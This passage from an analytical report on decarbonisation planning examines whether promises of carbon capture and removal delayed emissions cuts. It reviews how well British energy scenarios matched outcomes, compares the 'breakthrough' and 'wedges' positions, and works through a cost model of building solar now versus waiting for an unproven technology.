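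In reply to doubts about speed, the team argues that large energy equipment lasts 25 to 50 years, so 2% to 4% of it needs replacing each year, and growing demand adds another 2%. They conclude that clean technologies could replace about 95% of the energy system in 20 years without necessarily retiring anything early. That looks too optimistic. If all new equipment were clean from the start and 4% of the old equipment were retired each year, clean equipment would supply about 87% of energy after 20 years. If 2% were retired each year, it would supply 60%. Cars wear out sooner, which helps, but some power stations and factories would have to close early to reach 95%.

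### Promises that postpone action

Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argue that promises of future technology have helped to delay climate policy. In *The Co-evolution of Technological Promises, Modelling, Policies and Climate Change Targets* (2020), they divide the history of climate targets into five phases. Governments first aimed to stabilise the climate, then to cut emissions by a percentage, then to limit the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, then to stay within carbon budgets, and finally to limit the rise in temperature. Each phase had its favoured technologies, starting with nuclear power and later including carbon capture and then carbon removal.

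According to one account, modellers include a technology that might work, and their models then produce cheaper routes to the target with smaller emissions cuts in the near term. Governments adopt targets that fit those routes. When the technology falls short, a new kind of target and a new technology replace the old ones, and people lose track of the missed cuts.

Discounting helps explain why the models rely so heavily on distant solutions. Suppose a machine can remove carbon dioxide from the air for $350 a tonne in 2080, near the middle of what Sievert's team projected for direct air capture. At a discount rate of 5%, common in such models, that removal costs $25 a tonne in present value. A cost-minimizing model will then choose removal in 2080 over any cut today that costs more than $25 a tonne. At a discount rate of 2%, the present value is $120, and many more cuts are worth making now.

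In *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on carbon dioxide removal an "unjust and high-stakes gamble", because if it fails, people who did little to cause climate change will suffer most. They argued that governments should plan as if removal would never work at scale. In 2015, Anderson had found that of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, 344 used large-scale removal. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, which was already in the past.

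Klaus Lackner, a pioneer of direct air capture, and colleagues replied that calling carbon removal technologies a gamble would sideline options that the world may need. Both arguments have grown stronger since 2016, because emissions have kept rising, which increases the need for removal, while the machines to do it are still rare.

The promises were broken, but it is harder to show that they delayed emissions cuts. Governments had other reasons to put off cuts, including cost, elections and the growth of coal power in Asia, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the promises. Still, Britain's record fits McLaren and Markusson's account fairly well. The government cancelled its carbon capture competition in 2015, but its advisers' current plan uses biomass with carbon capture to offset around 40% of the emissions remaining in 2050.

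Delay has made the remaining emissions cuts much steeper. In the IEA's net-zero scenario, emissions fall by an average of 13.4% a year until 2050, according to *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), a report by the American research institute Resources for the Future. Emissions fell 5% in 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy.

### Eighty British scenarios, twenty years on

In *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (2025), Gharde, Larkin and colleagues at the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group, compared the assumptions in more than 80 British energy scenarios written between 2002 and 2009 with what happened.

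| | In the scenarios | In Britain by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | Working at scale in most | None at any power station |
| Coal power | Present, with or without capture, in all | Nearly gone, and the last plant closed in 2024 |
| Renewable power | Modest growth in most | More than ten times the 2002 level |
| Hydrogen | In about 40% of those from other groups, often for heating and transport | Used only as an industrial raw material |
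| Energy demand | Close to the actual level in one | 21% below 2002 |

The planners overestimated a technology that nobody had yet run at scale and underestimated one that was already growing. Gharde and colleagues conclude that scenarios should make the use of new technologies conditional on near-term tests of cost and speed, and include a fallback.

The team is checking its own centre's work, and the one scenario that got demand right came from that centre, Tyndall. Tyndall's other scenarios did no better than the rest on coal, and several relied heavily on hydrogen. The demand comparison is also rough. The team estimated each scenario's 2022 demand by drawing a straight line from its starting year to 2050, and actual demand fell partly because the economy grew slowly and factories moved abroad.

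Relying only on proven technologies can also be a mistake. Nuclear power was mature in 2002, but Britain has opened no new reactor since. Wind power was mature too, but unlike nuclear power it was getting cheaper and could be expanded in small steps. A planner in 2002 who trusted only what was already cheap would have left out both wind and solar power.

### Do we need breakthroughs?

Scientists have argued since the early 2000s about whether existing technology is enough to stabilize the climate. In *Advanced Technology Paths to Global Climate Stability* (2002), Martin Hoffert and 17 colleagues estimated that the world would need 15 to 30 terawatts of emissions-free power by 2050, more than the 12 terawatts it then used from all sources. They argued that no existing source could provide it because solar and wind power were too spread out and irregular, fission had problems with fuel and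 waste, and fusion didn't work yet. They called for urgent research on all of these, and on solar power stations in space.

Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow of Princeton disagreed two years later in *Stabilization Wedges*, claiming that humanity already had the know-how to solve the problem for the next half-century. Emissions were about 26 billion tonnes a year and on course to double by 2054. Holding them level would take seven "wedges", measures that would each grow from avoiding nothing to avoiding 3.7 billion tonnes a year. The paper listed 15 candidates, all already in use somewhere on an industrial scale.

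| Candidate | Needed for one wedge by 2054 | Position at the latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 2,000 GW | About 2,200 GW at the end of 2024 |
| Wind turbines | 2,000 GW | About 1,130 GW at the end of 2024 |
| Nuclear power | 700 GW of new reactors | Total capacity hardly changed since 2004 |
| Carbon capture | 3.7 billion tonnes a year | Capacity of 68 million tonnes in 2026 |

Solar capacity passed Pacala and Socolow's figure of 2,000 GW 30 years early, but today's 2,200 GW doesn't yet make a full wedge. They had 2,000 GW of panels replacing 700 GW of coal plants, which implies that panels would average about a third of their peak output. Real panels average about an eighth, so a full wedge would take around 5,000 GW. The world should reach that by about 2029 at the present rate of building.

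Even so, total emissions have not stayed level. Energy emissions were 38 billion tonnes in 2024, slightly above the 36 billion on a straight line to the doubling that Pacala and Socolow projected. The know-how existed, but the world used too little of it while energy demand grew. Pacala and Socolow's goal of keeping emissions level for 50 years was also easier than governments' current goal of reaching zero by 2050.

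*Dangerous Assumptions* (2008), by Roger Pielke, Tom Wigley and Christopher Green, pointed out that the IPCC's baseline scenarios, which were supposed to show a world without climate policy, already included two-thirds or more of the improvement needed to stabilise the climate. The scenarios assumed that businesses would become more efficient and switch to cleaner fuels on their own. If that didn't happen, governments would have to do far more than the reports suggested, and Pielke, Wigley and Green thought only enormous advances in energy technology would be enough.

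They were right to look for progress assumed in the baseline, because nobody has to defend it there. A wedge also leaves out this assumed progress, because it counts only emissions cuts beyond a baseline that already includes some improvement.

For electricity and cars, the existing-technology side has the better record. Solar panels, wind turbines and lithium-ion batteries were all on sale in 2004, and they are now cheap enough to replace coal plants and petrol cars in much of the world. Yet their prices fell partly because of the research that Hoffert's side wanted, so the disagreement depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Few buyers in 2002 would have considered a solar panel that was more than 90% cheaper the same technology.

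People who argue that clean energy still needs breakthroughs have the stronger case on steel, cement, ships and aircraft, where clean options are mostly still at the demonstration stage. Governments have neglected these sectors. Public spending on energy research in the IEA's member countries is just over 0.04% of GDP, less than half the early-1980s level, according to the IEA's *Promising new technologies face market uncertainty*. Heavy industry and long-distance transport receive only 17% of the money for demonstration projects.

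The old dispute continues in newer reports. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), from a coalition of business and finance leaders, calls the transition "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge". Its evidence comes mostly from solar panels, batteries and electric cars. It also reports that clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in energy demand in 2025, and that heavy industry will need carbon prices and more public support.

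### Building now or waiting

A government that doubts today's technology can build with it or wait for something better. Suppose it can spend $100 billion now on solar plants and batteries to replace old coal plants. Or it can wait ten years for a new product, perhaps a small factory-built reactor, that would do the same job for $40 billion and has a probability *p* of arriving in time. While the government waits, the coal plants do $5 billion of damage a year. If the new product doesn't arrive, the government buys solar plants and batteries, which by then cost $80 billion because other countries have kept building them. All amounts are in today's money.

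expected cost of waiting = 50 + 40p + 80(1 − p) = 130 − 40p

| Chance that the product arrives | Building now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $126 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion | $110 billion |
| 75% | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 90% | $100 billion | $94 billion |

Waiting lowers the expected cost only if the product has more than a 75% chance of arriving. A government that builds now spends $100 billion. One that waits spends $90 billion if the product arrives and $130 billion if it doesn't. Waiting therefore either saves $10 billion or adds $30 billion, so the product must be more than three times as likely to arrive as not.

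Whether waiting costs less than building depends on the yearly damage and on whether prices keep falling. If the damage were $2 billion a year, waiting would never cost more, even with no chance of a new product, because the fall in the price of solar plants would cover the damage. A steelworks that could only run on very expensive hydrogen might be in that position. But if every country waited, and solar plants and batteries therefore stayed at $100 billion, the chance of a new product would have to be above 83% for waiting to cost less.

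Few unproven energy products have warranted a forecast of a 75% chance of arriving within ten years. Companies abandoned most of the carbon capture capacity they planned, and only 3% of the technologies on the IEA's list moved up two steps in five years. Ordinary improvement in a product already on sale is much more likely, and a government that builds now still benefits from part of it because its later purchases will be cheaper. It can also switch to the new product, if it has arrived, when the first plants wear out.

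Some climate damage, such as the loss of an ice sheet, is permanent. The example treats all damage as if money could make up for it, so waiting is riskier than the table suggests.

### Rules that analysts draw

Way's team wants governments to treat energy policy as a set of bets and plan for the whole range of possible costs. A solar power target should still make sense whether the 2050 price is $10 or $40 per megawatt-hour. The British government learned this in 2023, when it based its maximum price for offshore wind on optimistic assumptions and no developer bid.

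A second rule is to back several technologies, because nobody can tell which will succeed. In *Implications of uncertainty in technology cost projections for least-cost decarbonized electricity systems*, Duan and Caldeira (2023) found the cheapest electricity system for each of the 729 combinations of an American laboratory's low, middle and high cost projections for six technologies. The role of geothermal power depended heavily on the cost of the others. If its cost alone fell to 27% of today's level, it would dominate a system without emissions. If wind also became cheap, geothermal would lose much of its share, and if everything became cheap, it would disappear. A technology can therefore succeed in the laboratory and still not sell, as happened with solar thermal plants.

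The model is deliberately simple. It builds an American grid from scratch, ignores planning disputes, and treats the three projections as equally likely, which favors technologies that have never become cheaper. The case for backing a variety of technologies doesn't depend on these simplifications. Still, no government can back 640 technologies, and the IEA accepts that some will and should lose to better rivals.

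Fixed review dates help a government drop technologies that fail. In the example above, suppose a pilot plant will show after three years whether the new product will work. If the pilot fails, the government has lost $15 billion in damage while waiting and pays $94 billion to build solar plants, for a total of $109 billion. If it succeeds, the government waits the remaining seven years and spends $90 billion in total. With the review, waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of success is above 47%, compared with 75% without it.

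A government that drops a requirement after a review also needs a replacement for it. When California's regulator dropped the early years of its electric-car rule in 1996, the big carmakers promised in return to run demonstration fleets of battery cars and to sell cleaner cars nationwide. In *The promise and the proof*, Gharde (2025) calls for contingency plans as well as milestones, so that a missed date triggers another way of cutting the same emissions.

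Gharde wants planners to treat unproven technologies as "high-risk additions, not foundations", which is close to what Anderson and Peters asked for in 2016. This approach works well for electricity, where planners can use proven options instead. In cement or long-haul flight, proven options can't remove all emissions, so without new technology planners must either reduce demand or admit that some emissions will continue. Tyndall researchers favour reducing demand, and ten experts at a workshop they ran in February 2026 agreed that it should be a core part of every set of scenarios, according to the Tyndall Centre's *Decarbonising the UK Revisited*.

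The evidence for what demand policy can achieve is weaker than Gharde and colleagues suggest. They cite Brussels, which required very low heating demand in all new buildings and cut its emissions by 18% between 2004 and 2015. But the region only passed that law in 2011, so other causes, including earlier subsidies, must explain much of the fall.

Treating a product as a bonus could also deprive it of funding, since companies rarely build a first plant without a customer. The IEA recommends that governments commit, before a product is ready, to buying its early output or paying for results. Governments can do this and still follow Gharde's rule if they keep funding separate from carbon accounting. For example, a government can pay for a carbon removal plant this year but leave the tonnes it removes out of the carbon budget until the plant has run for a few years.
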